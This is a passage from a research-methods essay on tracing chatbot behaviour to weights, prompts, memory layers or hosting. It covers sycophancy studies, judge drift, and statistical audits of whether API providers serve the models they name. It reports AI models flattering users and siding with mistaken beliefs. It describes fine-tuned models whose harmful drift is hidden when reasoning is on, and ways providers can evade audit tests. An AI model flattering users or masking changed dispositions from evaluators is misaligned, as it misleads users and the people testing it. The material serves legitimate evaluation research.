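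However, the real components are usually unavailable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots because the APIs do not expose them, so they made their own version. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation history or a short memory profile distilled from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted these conflicts from Reddit posts by people who the forum judged had behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

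| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

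For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user.

Jain and colleagues also gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, with no information about the student. This alone raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. More than half of Llama's 25-point rise with real conversations may therefore come from having a long text in the prompt. Without this control, a researcher would probably have attributed the whole rise to Llama adapting to the user. Llama's figures should be treated with some caution because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and they had to exclude those.

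*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) separated the memory layer into smaller parts. The researchers generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and passed them to three commercial memory systems that developers can add to their chatbots. Later they asked the models a related question. They measured sycophancy by how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6 per cent of the time with the full conversation in its prompt and 40.2 per cent of the time with notes from a memory system called Mem0. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 switched 69.8 per cent of the time with Mem0.

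On these questions, Mem0 added an average of only 47 tokens to the prompt. Its notes tended to include the user's opinion but not the assistant's correction. Making the assistant more critical of the mistaken belief barely changed the result with Mem0 (from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent), but it helped with Zep, which also seems to keep some of what the assistant said.

A memory system supplies both the notes and a prompt that presents them to the model. Bensal and colleagues varied these separately. On the moral questions, the rates of sycophancy were:

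| What the model received | With a minimal prompt | With the memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| The extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The effect attributed to each part depends on the order in which a researcher adds them. With the full conversation and a minimal prompt, the result is 12.6 per cent. Changing the prompt and switching to the notes raises it to 31.2 per cent. If the researcher changes the prompt first, that adds 8.8 points and the notes then add 9.8, so the two parts look about equally important. If the researcher switches to the notes first, they add 15.1 points and the prompt adds only 3.5. A study that adds layers in a single order should therefore not present the increase at each step as that layer's share of the effect.

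It also helps to check that a layer did anything. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, but the model used a median of 7. A researcher who recorded only the budget might have concluded that reasoning does not affect the model's answers, even though the model had hardly reasoned.

Long histories are harder to test because no single conversation is typical. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations drifted from their usual assistant manner during long programming sessions, but the size of the drift depended on which AI judge measured it. The main comparison also used only one session, with two others as a check.

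This method can show that a certain kind of layer is enough to produce a behaviour in a particular model. Showing that the same layer causes the behaviour in the product requires the provider's real prompt and memory software.

### When neither the weights nor the prompt is enough

The notes and the prompt in Bensal and colleagues' experiment overlapped, so together they added less than the sum of their separate effects. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on another. Interactions can also work in the other direction, with two harmless changes producing a large effect together. These invented flattery rates show an extreme case:

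| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20% | 22% |
| New weights | 21% | 45% |

The new weights alone add 1 point and the new prompt alone adds 2, but together they add 25. The interaction is the part that the separate effects do not explain:

45 − 21 − 22 + 20 = 22 points

Those 22 points can't sensibly be divided between the new weights and the new prompt, because undoing either change removes all of them. A researcher who downloaded the new weights and ran them with the old prompt would find 21 per cent flattery and might wrongly conclude that the weights did not contribute to the problem.

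In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that the effect of a model's weights on its behaviour depended on whether reasoning was switched on. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the proportion that was subtly harmful, then tested whether they had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. With reasoning switched on, a copy whose training advice was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice, and a difference appeared only when the harmful proportion reached 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the same copies behaved steadily worse as the proportion of harmful advice increased.

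Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide some of the change, roughly half as much as real reasoning did, although Kaplan is less certain of this estimate. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on having a reasoning passage, whatever it contains.

Training could alter a model's weights in spring without any visible effect until a shorter thinking time exposed the difference in autumn. Users would naturally blame the autumn update and date the change too late. Kaplan produced such a change deliberately in a small model, so his experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it has happened in a hosted chatbot.

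Testing every combination of parts is the surest way to find interactions, but each part that a researcher can switch on or off doubles the number of combinations, so five parts give 32. Researchers can run fewer tests by adding each part separately to the bare model and removing each part separately from the complete system. In the invented example, adding the new prompt to the old weights raises flattery by 2 points, while removing it from the complete new system lowers flattery by 24. A difference that large shows that the prompt's effect depends on the weights.

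### A frozen model as a control

A researcher can investigate whether a chatbot has changed since an earlier test even if its weights are secret, but the test may have changed too. Many studies use an AI judge to grade replies, and the judge's provider can update it. An update to the testing software could also affect the scores.

A frozen local model helps to detect changes in the test itself. On every test date, the researcher gives it the same prompts as the chatbot and uses the same judge to score both. Since the local model's weights and settings have not changed, any shift in its scores must come from chance or from the test. Kirgis and colleagues had a rough version of this control in GPT-4o, whose behaviour stayed about the same between August and October 2025 while GPT-5's reversed. But GPT-4o was also running on OpenAI's servers, so it could have changed as well.

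Testing a hosted and a local model side by side is not enough to show where a behaviour comes from. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini through the API with a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B, repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times to measure how much each model's answers varied between runs. The models differ in their weights and their hosting, so the comparison cannot show which of these makes one more variable. To detect a change in the hosted model, the researcher would have to repeat the whole test later and compare how much each model's answers had changed.

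In a hypothetical example, a researcher sends 200 prompts to each model in January and another 200 in June, and a judge marks each reply as flattering or not.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Frozen local model | 20% | 26% | +6 points |

The frozen model's rise is an estimate of how much the test itself has drifted. Subtracting it from the chatbot's rise gives the difference in differences:

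(45 − 30) − (26 − 20) = 9 points

All four percentages are subject to chance. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent replies, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances add up, so the margin for a 95 per cent interval is

1.96 × √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74) / 200] ≈ 0.125

or 12.5 points. The interval runs from −3.5 to 21.5 points, so these results are compatible with no change in the chatbot.

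Two hundred prompts are too few to tell whether the chatbot changed more than the frozen model, which serves as the control. The chatbot's rise of 15 points is statistically significant, with a margin of about 9.4, while the frozen model's rise of 6 points is not, with a margin of about 8.2. Someone who looks at each model separately could easily miss this and conclude that the chatbot changed and the control did not.

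With 1,000 prompts per cell and the same percentages, the margin falls to about 5.6 points, so the interval runs from 3.4 to 14.6. This is good evidence that the chatbot changed, if the assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the replies are independent. Test sets often include several versions of the same question, and a model that flatters in response to one version will probably flatter in response to the others. Two of Kaplan's sets each contain 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts, so he treats the question as the unit of analysis. If the invented study also used six wordings per question, and replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, its 200 prompts would give only as much information as about 80 independent ones. The margin would grow from 12.5 to nearly 20 points. Using the same prompts in January and June usually shrinks the margin, because the researcher can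 compare the replies to each prompt across the two months, which removes some of the variation between prompts.

The calculation also assumes that the change in the judge added the same number of points to both models' scores, which may not be true. If the June judge marks 30 per cent more replies as flattering in any set, that would explain the frozen model's rise from 20 to 26 per cent. It would also raise the chatbot's score from 30 to 39 per cent without any change in the chatbot, but the calculation would subtract only 6 of those 9 points. The frozen model works best as a control if its January score is close to the chatbot's, because a model that almost never flatters would produce few borderline replies for a stricter judge to mark differently.

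Real judges' scores shift unevenly. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the same judge grade the same replies again with a stricter scoring prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, average helpfulness scores fell by 0.15 and complexity scores by only 0.04, while verbosity scores rose slightly. Overall quality scores for a separate set of summaries fell by 0.23. Replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another had smaller effects, from −0.01 to +0.07. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that no single correction can restore the old scores when a new judge also ranks some replies in a different order.

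A better solution is to store every reply and have the June judge grade the January ones again. This isolates the judge's drift, because the replies are identical. Continuing with invented numbers:

| | January replies, January judge | January replies, June judge | June replies, June judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| Frozen local model | 20% | 25% | 26% |

The judge's new standards account for 7 points of the chatbot's 15-point rise and 5 points of the frozen model's 6-point rise, and differences in the replies account for the rest. The original estimate of 9 points therefore combined a 7-point difference in the replies with 2 points that arose because the judge's new standards raised the chatbot's score more than the frozen model's.

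Researchers can avoid much of this by using an open-weight judge and fixing its version too. The judge may not need to be very large. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that moving up one size gave a robust improvement only from 1.7 to 4 billion. Larger judges were still biased by the order and length of the answers, though less so.

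The frozen model is still useful with a fixed judge, because it can reveal other faults in the test. For example, another AI model may play the user in a long conversation. If that model changes, the chatbot will receive different messages, and regrading its replies will not correct for this.

Kaplan recommends first running a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero. If it isn't, the test is too noisy or has a fault. He also recommends reporting how large a change the test could have missed. With 200 prompts per cell, a measured difference of exactly zero would still be compatible with a true change of about 12 points in either direction.

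Testing on many dates also makes a false alarm more likely, because each test can produce one. Li simulated a common method of monitoring judges, which repeats a test at the 5 per cent level whenever a new score arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs on one dataset and 67 per cent on another, although nothing had changed. Weekly tests of a chatbot therefore need a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated testing.

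Even a clear result would show only that something in the hosted service had changed, not which part. *Silent Updates* notes that outsiders cannot directly tell whether a change in a closed API comes from the model or its deployment.

### Using another model as a stand-in

Researchers who cannot download a chatbot's weights sometimes study an open-weight model instead. If the open model flatters people when run without any product layers, then flattery can arise without the chatbot provider's layers. Michaelov and colleagues accept this kind of existence proof. The result does not show why the closed chatbot flatters people, since a system prompt could be the cause there.

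The comparison is more plausible when the local model is related to the chatbot's model. OpenAI's gpt-oss may share some training methods with the models in ChatGPT, but it has different weights, and training can make models from the same company behave differently. In Jain and colleagues' study, a memory profile raised sycophancy by 16 points in OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini but had no significant effect in OpenAI's GPT 5.1.

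Their results also show that an unrelated model can be a misleading stand-in. Memory profiles raised Gemini's sycophancy by 45 points but made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout's, so someone using Llama to study Gemini's memory would have missed the effect. Jain and colleagues suggest that Llama may have been poor at building useful profiles. If so, its result is weak evidence of how other models respond to good ones.

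Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, recommend that researchers include an open-weight model as a baseline whenever they can choose which model to study. They also ask researchers to report how often the open and commercial models agree, and to publish enough material for others to repeat the open part of the study. This is a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("must"), and they allow exceptions, such as when participants cannot reasonably repeat their tasks with a second model or when the language model is incidental to the research.

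A review of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, which the 22 authors cite, supports their concern about replication. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied research materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, found persistent gaps in code, software versions and documentation across 640 papers. An open model solves only part of this problem, since a study with downloadable weights but no usable code is still hard to repeat.

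Following the advice makes the study replicable, at least for the part that uses the open model, but it does not show where a behaviour comes from. Suppose a commercial model and an open one agree on 80 per cent of coding tasks. Their disagreement on the other 20 per cent could come from different training, a hidden system prompt or different decoding settings, and the agreement rate does not show which. Where the models agree, they could do so for different reasons or make the same mistakes.

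Baltes and colleagues also call the open model a "stable reference point", because commercial models can change silently between tests. It serves this purpose only if researchers run it repeatedly. If they run the baseline only in March, they can't use it to tell whether the commercial model or the test had changed by September. Running it again in September would take little extra work and make it the frozen control described above. The recommendation doesn't include this repeat run, but the guidelines could easily add it.

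### What each result allows a researcher to conclude

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The product and a local copy of its weights both show the behaviour | The weights can produce it without the product layers | Whether the layers strengthen or weaken it in the product |
| The product shows it and the local copy does not | Something that differs between the two set-ups contributes | Whether that is a layer, a setting, the serving software or different weights |
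| Adding one layer to the local model produces it | A layer of this kind is enough with these weights and conditions | Whether the provider's own layer has the same effect |
| Only a combination of weights and layer produces it | The two interact | Nothing to divide: neither has a separate share of the interaction |
| The hosted chatbot changes more than the frozen model, by more than the margin of error | The hosted service has changed, if the test drifted equally for both | Which part of the service changed |
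| Both change by about the same amount | Drift in the test could explain the result | Whether the chatbot also changed by less than the margin of error |
| A stand-in model shows the behaviour | It can arise without that provider's layers | Why the closed chatbot shows it |
| A stand-in model does not show it | That model did not show it under these conditions | Almost everything about the closed chatbot |

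Failing to reproduce a chatbot's behaviour locally does not prove that the provider caused it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the downloaded weights do not, the system prompt may be responsible, but the local model may also have received a shorter history, used a different template or run at another precision. The behaviour may also be rare. If it occurs in 2 per cent of replies, a researcher who runs the prompt 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it. Seeing no cases in 50 runs rules out only rates above about 6 per cent.

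A researcher can make such a failure more informative by checking that the test can detect the behaviour, for example by telling the local model to flatter the user and confirming that the judge notices. Kaplan used a more demanding version of this check when he trained models on known proportions of harmful advice. If the test detects a deliberate change but finds nothing in several hundred ordinary runs, the weights are unlikely to produce the behaviour often under those conditions. They might still produce it with the provider's own prompt, so the next test should add the closest available copy of that prompt.

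## Testing whether a hosted service runs the weights it names

When other companies host an open-weight model, a researcher can compare their endpoints' replies with those of a local run to check whether the companies are using the published weights.

Simple checks are a poor way to tell whether a hosted service runs the weights it names. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several APIs at temperature 0 and ran the same prompts locally on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The replies never matched exactly, but small rounding differences can cause this even when the weights are the same. When asked what they were, models usually gave their family and developer but could not reliably state their size or precision, and a one-line system prompt often made Gemma, Mistral or Qwen claim to be Llama. Benchmark scores were too coarse to reveal quantisation.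 Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8.

### Comparing two samples of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two samples of text could have come from the same distribution. The researcher sends the same prompts, with the same decoding settings, to the endpoint and to the local weights, and collects several replies to each prompt from both.

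The test needs a measure of how similar two replies are, called a kernel and written *k*. Gao and colleagues use one based on Hamming distance, which lines up two replies and counts the positions where they have the same token. If *a* and *a*′ are two local replies, *b* and *b*′ are two replies from the endpoint, and E means the average over all such pairs, the difference between the two sides is

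MMD² = E *k*(*a*, *a*′) + E *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 E *k*(*a*, *b*)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the local model and the endpoint have the same distribution of replies, a local reply resembles an endpoint reply as much as it resembles another local reply, and the terms cancel. The result is positive when replies more closely resemble others from the same source.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and a fruit, and each side answers three times:

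| Local replies | Endpoint replies |
|---|---|
| red apple | red pear |
| red apple | blue pear |
| red pear | blue pear |

The three pairs of local replies match in 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 4/3. The endpoint's replies have the same average. The nine pairs made up of one local and one endpoint reply have 6 matches in total, an average of 2/3. So

MMD² = 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 ≈ 1.33

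To find out whether 1.33 is unusually large, the researcher pools the six replies and divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, ignoring where they came from. Of the 20 possible divisions, four give 1.33, eight give 0.22 and eight give −0.89. (The estimate can be negative because it leaves out comparisons of a reply with itself.) The p-value is the share of divisions that give 1.33 or more, so it is 4/20, or 0.20. A difference this large would therefore be fairly common even if both sides ran the same model. With only three replies per side, the p-value could not fall below 0.10 even if the two sides had nothing in common.

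Real tests use more replies and compare only replies to the same prompt. There are then too many possible divisions to list, so the software shuffles the replies at random, perhaps 1,000 times.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, or how often it detects a real difference. They used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and cut off the replies at 50 tokens. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

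### The Llama endpoints of 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. Running a model at 16 bits is common, so they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit local runs. They flagged 11: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint they tested at Azure, Together and Deepinfra passed. They disclose that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, and that the company did not see the results before publication.

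The result depended on the prompts. Eight of the 11 endpoints failed on the Wikipedia prompts. The other three failed only on coding questions or general instructions, which the researchers tried on just the smaller models.

Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its replies also varied less. When the model had to continue a reference to a book of interviews, all three printed replies from Perplexity named the same publisher and year, while the local replies differed. Either a lower temperature than the researchers requested or different weights could cause this. Hosting companies have changed their models and software since then, so these results don't show how the same companies' services behave today.

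### One reply from the endpoint, a hundred from the local model

Sending an endpoint the same prompt ten times costs money and may reveal the test to the provider. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint only once and collect 100 replies to that prompt from the local weights. Their 100 prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they should look like ordinary traffic.

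The local model then scores every reply, including the endpoint's. For each token in a reply, it sorts all possible next tokens from most to least likely and records the position of the token that appears. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so a reply full of unlikely tokens gets a high score. If the endpoint's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100 local replies, its rank is 0.37. When both sides run the same model, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's replies tend to contain tokens that are unlikely under the local model, the ranks cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven the ranks are.

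Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that use a substitute for only some requests. They averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted replies, from none to all, to get a score between 0 and 1. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, but only from 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions, nearly all of which the test missed. It was much better at detecting hidden system prompts with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, scoring from 0.86 to 0.89. This helps catch tampering, but it also means an added prompt can look like a change of weights.

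On live services, the test found a difference from the local model in over 95 per cent of trials for Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita. It usually found no difference for Gemma 2 9B at Nebius or Mistral 7B at Hugging Face. Gao and colleagues' test, however, flagged Mistral every time, apparently because it compares replies position by position and a missing space at the start of each reply had moved every character one place to the left. With the space restored, their test flagged Mistral in only 21 per cent of trials.

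### When the reference is another endpoint

Both tests are hard to run if the model is too large for the researcher's hardware, and a local comparison is impossible if the weights are secret. In either case, the researcher can compare the endpoint with one they trust, such as the developer's own API.

One cheap method relies on language models being poor at choosing at random. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models on OpenRouter for numbers, colours, animals and similar things, using ten questions in four languages. Collecting all the answers cost about $34. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, while answers from different models were typically 0.46 apart.

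With all 40 combinations of question and language, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that it wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of substitutes. This is good for such a cheap test, but it can mislead someone who checks many endpoints. If 5 out of 100 endpoints had the wrong model, the test would flag about five of those and about seven genuine ones. It was also less accurate when the reference came from a different hosting company, a comparison many people would want to make.

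Bruckner's most striking result was for Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Its answers were 0.141 away from those of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which is about as close as two samples from one model. He also compared 34 pairs of hosts that served the same model. Ten of these pairs were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. That threshold is lower than the typical distance between different models, so it does not support Bruckner's description of the ten pairs as further apart than two distinct models typically are. GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 at OpenAI, for example, were 0.39 apart, while different models were typically 0.46 apart. Llama 3.2 3B is a much clearer case, with a distance of 0.72 between Cloudflare and Parasail.

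Resellers known as relays pass requests on to other companies' models, and users have even less idea what they are getting. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a service with five questions, each with a limited set of possible answers and each asked 50 times. It compares how often each answer appears with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official API, or from the researchers' own servers for gpt-oss and NVIDIA's Nemotron. For the four models whose costs the paper examined, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time. That average covers 15 substitutes for every endpoint serving the model it names, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

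Studies of live relays, which resell access to models, have found apparent substitutions. *KBF* (2026) flagged 7 of 28 relay endpoints using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, to which a model may repeatedly give a specific answer that other models do not. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found a relay selling "GPT-5" whose replies matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and another selling "GPT-4o mini" whose replies matched Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher who uses a relay should therefore test the endpoint before attributing its behaviour to the advertised model.

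### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

A researcher can check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing its current replies with earlier ones, without local weights or a trusted reference. However, if the endpoint has served the wrong model all along, this comparison will not reveal it.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests before comparing two periods. They calculate a p-value using the same kind of shuffling as Gao and colleagues. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

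They monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The results show that a published set of weights can behave differently from month to month under the same name. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so the higher count for those models does not show that hosts change them more often than closed ones. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, as they would after a small edit to the tokenizer.

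Many endpoints do not return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for these endpoints that uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature 0, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the weights. But when two tokens are tied, a tiny change can make the model produce one of them every time. The researchers find these prompts, called border inputs, by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers.

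They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later collect three more for each input to check for changes. A single input would give many false alarms, because if two tokens are equally likely, the chance that three answers are all the same is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 per cent, even when nothing has changed. They therefore average over the five inputs and count a change only if the answers were stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after.

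In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight changes. Together's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had begun sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. Anyone who kept the old name in their software and did not read the changelog would have kept recording the wrong model. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers suspect that the other two hosts did something similar.

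The tests differ greatly in cost and in what can defeat them:

| Test | Reference | Reported cost | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | Local weights or an earlier sample | Under $1 per audit | Misses small differences in precision; formatting can cause false alarms |
| Zhu and colleagues' rank test | Local weights | 100 API requests and 10,000 local replies | Misses most 8-bit versions |
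| Bruckner's one-word answers | Trusted endpoint | A few cents at most for 240 requests | Excludes models with compulsory hidden reasoning |
| Miao and colleagues' limited-choice questions | Trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 for 250 requests | Changed settings can cause a rejection |
| Log-probability tracking | The endpoint's own past | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Only 23 per cent of working OpenRouter endpoints returned log-probabilities |
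| Border inputs | The endpoint's own past | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Found no usable input on about a quarter of endpoints; hidden reasoning blocks it |

The two yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. At the same prices, hourly checks with Gao and colleagues' test would cost $146 a year.

### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

In August 2025, Willison wrote about a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis of services hosting gpt-oss-120b. With reasoning set to "high", several hosts scored 93.3 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics test, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting and treated every request as "medium". This fits OpenAI's model card, which reports 80.0 per cent for "medium". A statistical test might have flagged Azure's endpoint, and users were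 getting worse answers, but the fault did not involve the weights.

Serving software can affect a model's results even when the settings are correct. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models in six serving programs, with the same 16-bit weights, prompts, temperature of 0 and type of graphics card. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 78.5 per cent on school mathematics problems in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard program, and 61.9 per cent in Ollama. A larger Qwen model's scores on the same problems varied by only 0.1 points. Some of the differences came from default settings that a researcher can correct, and others from methods that make the programs faster.

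This problem affects the local reference as well as the host. A researcher who used Ollama as the reference for that DeepSeek model might accuse an honest company of changing the weights. It would be safer to first run the test on the same local weights in two serving programs. If it finds a difference, it will probably find one at an honest host too.

Hosts of the same open-weight model still varied widely in 2026. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of six such models. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40 and 75 per cent at 11 hosts on a short mathematics test, but 100 per cent at all nine hosts tested on an easy classification task. Chance probably accounts for some of the spread in the mathematics scores. But in larger tests of 100 to 150 questions, one host's copy of the model scored close to the others on general knowledge and far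 below them on problems that took several steps of reasoning, so a check that used only knowledge questions would have missed the difference.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that expensive hosts were usually faster, but that price had almost no correlation with accuracy. The typical rank correlation between the two, within each combination of model and task, was 0.05. Hosts of the same model also differed in context length, so some may lose the start of a long conversation, as Ollama can.

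### What a significant difference does not show

A small p-value shows that two sets of replies probably came from different distributions, but it does not identify the cause. Miao and colleagues say this of their own test, which can reject an endpoint when only its settings have changed. They offer a second step that finds the known model whose answers most closely match the endpoint's. It can also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute. But this step can only choose among its candidate models, so it may still pick one when the real cause is a hidden prompt or faulty software.

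A researcher with local weights can test more explanations by quantising their own copy, adding a likely system prompt or changing the temperature, then checking whether the copy's replies become indistinguishable from the endpoint's. A match would make that change a plausible explanation, though another change might produce the same replies.

A statistically significant difference may also be too small for users to notice. Larger samples can reveal smaller differences, and few people would notice the effect of a single step of fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues compared their measure of distance with differences in accuracy on coding problems, and found that distance accounted for only 39 per cent of the variation in those differences. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart because they got the same problems wrong in different ways. As with quantisation, only a test of the behaviour in question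 can show whether a difference matters.

If a test finds no difference, the weights may still differ. The rank test would usually miss an 8-bit copy, and tests that check only the first token would miss a change that makes the model stop writing sooner.

### Providers that try to pass the test

The tests work less well against a provider that wants to hide a substitution. Cai and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when only 20 per cent of replies came from an 8-bit version. With smaller models, its power was below 20 per cent even when every reply came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues reported a median power of 77.4 per cent, but that figure also covered watermarks and coarser 4-bit versions, which are easier to detect. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues chose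 ordinary prompts to make this harder, but did not test whether a provider could still spot them.

Comparing the service's log-probabilities with those from a local run gives stronger evidence, because even small changes to the weights affect them. But log-probabilities also vary with the software and the graphics card, and a provider can stop supplying them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider.

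Secure hardware has been proposed as a way to check a hosted model's weights directly, without inferring their identity from its replies. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can issue a signed statement about the software and data loaded into it. If the statement included a digest of the weights, a user could compare it with the digest of the published files. The user would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the serving software would have to be open so that outsiders could check what else was running.

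Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a model by running Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 2.9 per cent fewer tokens per second and took 16 per cent longer to produce the first token. The loss of speed would be modest for a busy service. The main obstacle is that hosting companies have to install the system and agree to issue the statements, and a company that is secretly substituting models has little reason to do so.

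## DeepSeek: the same model family on a laptop, in the cloud and in the official app

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and also runs them in its own app, so outsiders can study the models' refusals on Chinese politics with and without the layers the app adds. People began to ask where the refusals came from as soon as the app became popular. In January, Meyer (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that many people outside China were encountering Chinese censorship for the first time. Fortune's full headline described the censorship as "built in", which could mean built into the weights or into the app.

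### Two questions in three places

That month a blogger tried to find out which it was by asking DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen whether any politically significant event happened in China in 1989 and whether Xi Jinping is a good president. The blogger asked both models these questions on a laptop, on the companies' official chat sites, and on Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France.

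| Where the model ran | DeepSeek on 1989 | DeepSeek on Xi | Qwen on 1989 | Qwen on Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Official site | Refused | Refused | Answered | Error message |
| Nebius | Refused | Answered in Chinese, in the style of state media | Answered | Answered |

The blogger concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud and that the downloaded models are willing to answer. The Nebius row doesn't fit this well, because a European hosting company has little reason to block questions about 1989. DeepSeek's refusal there suggests that the censorship comes from the weights.

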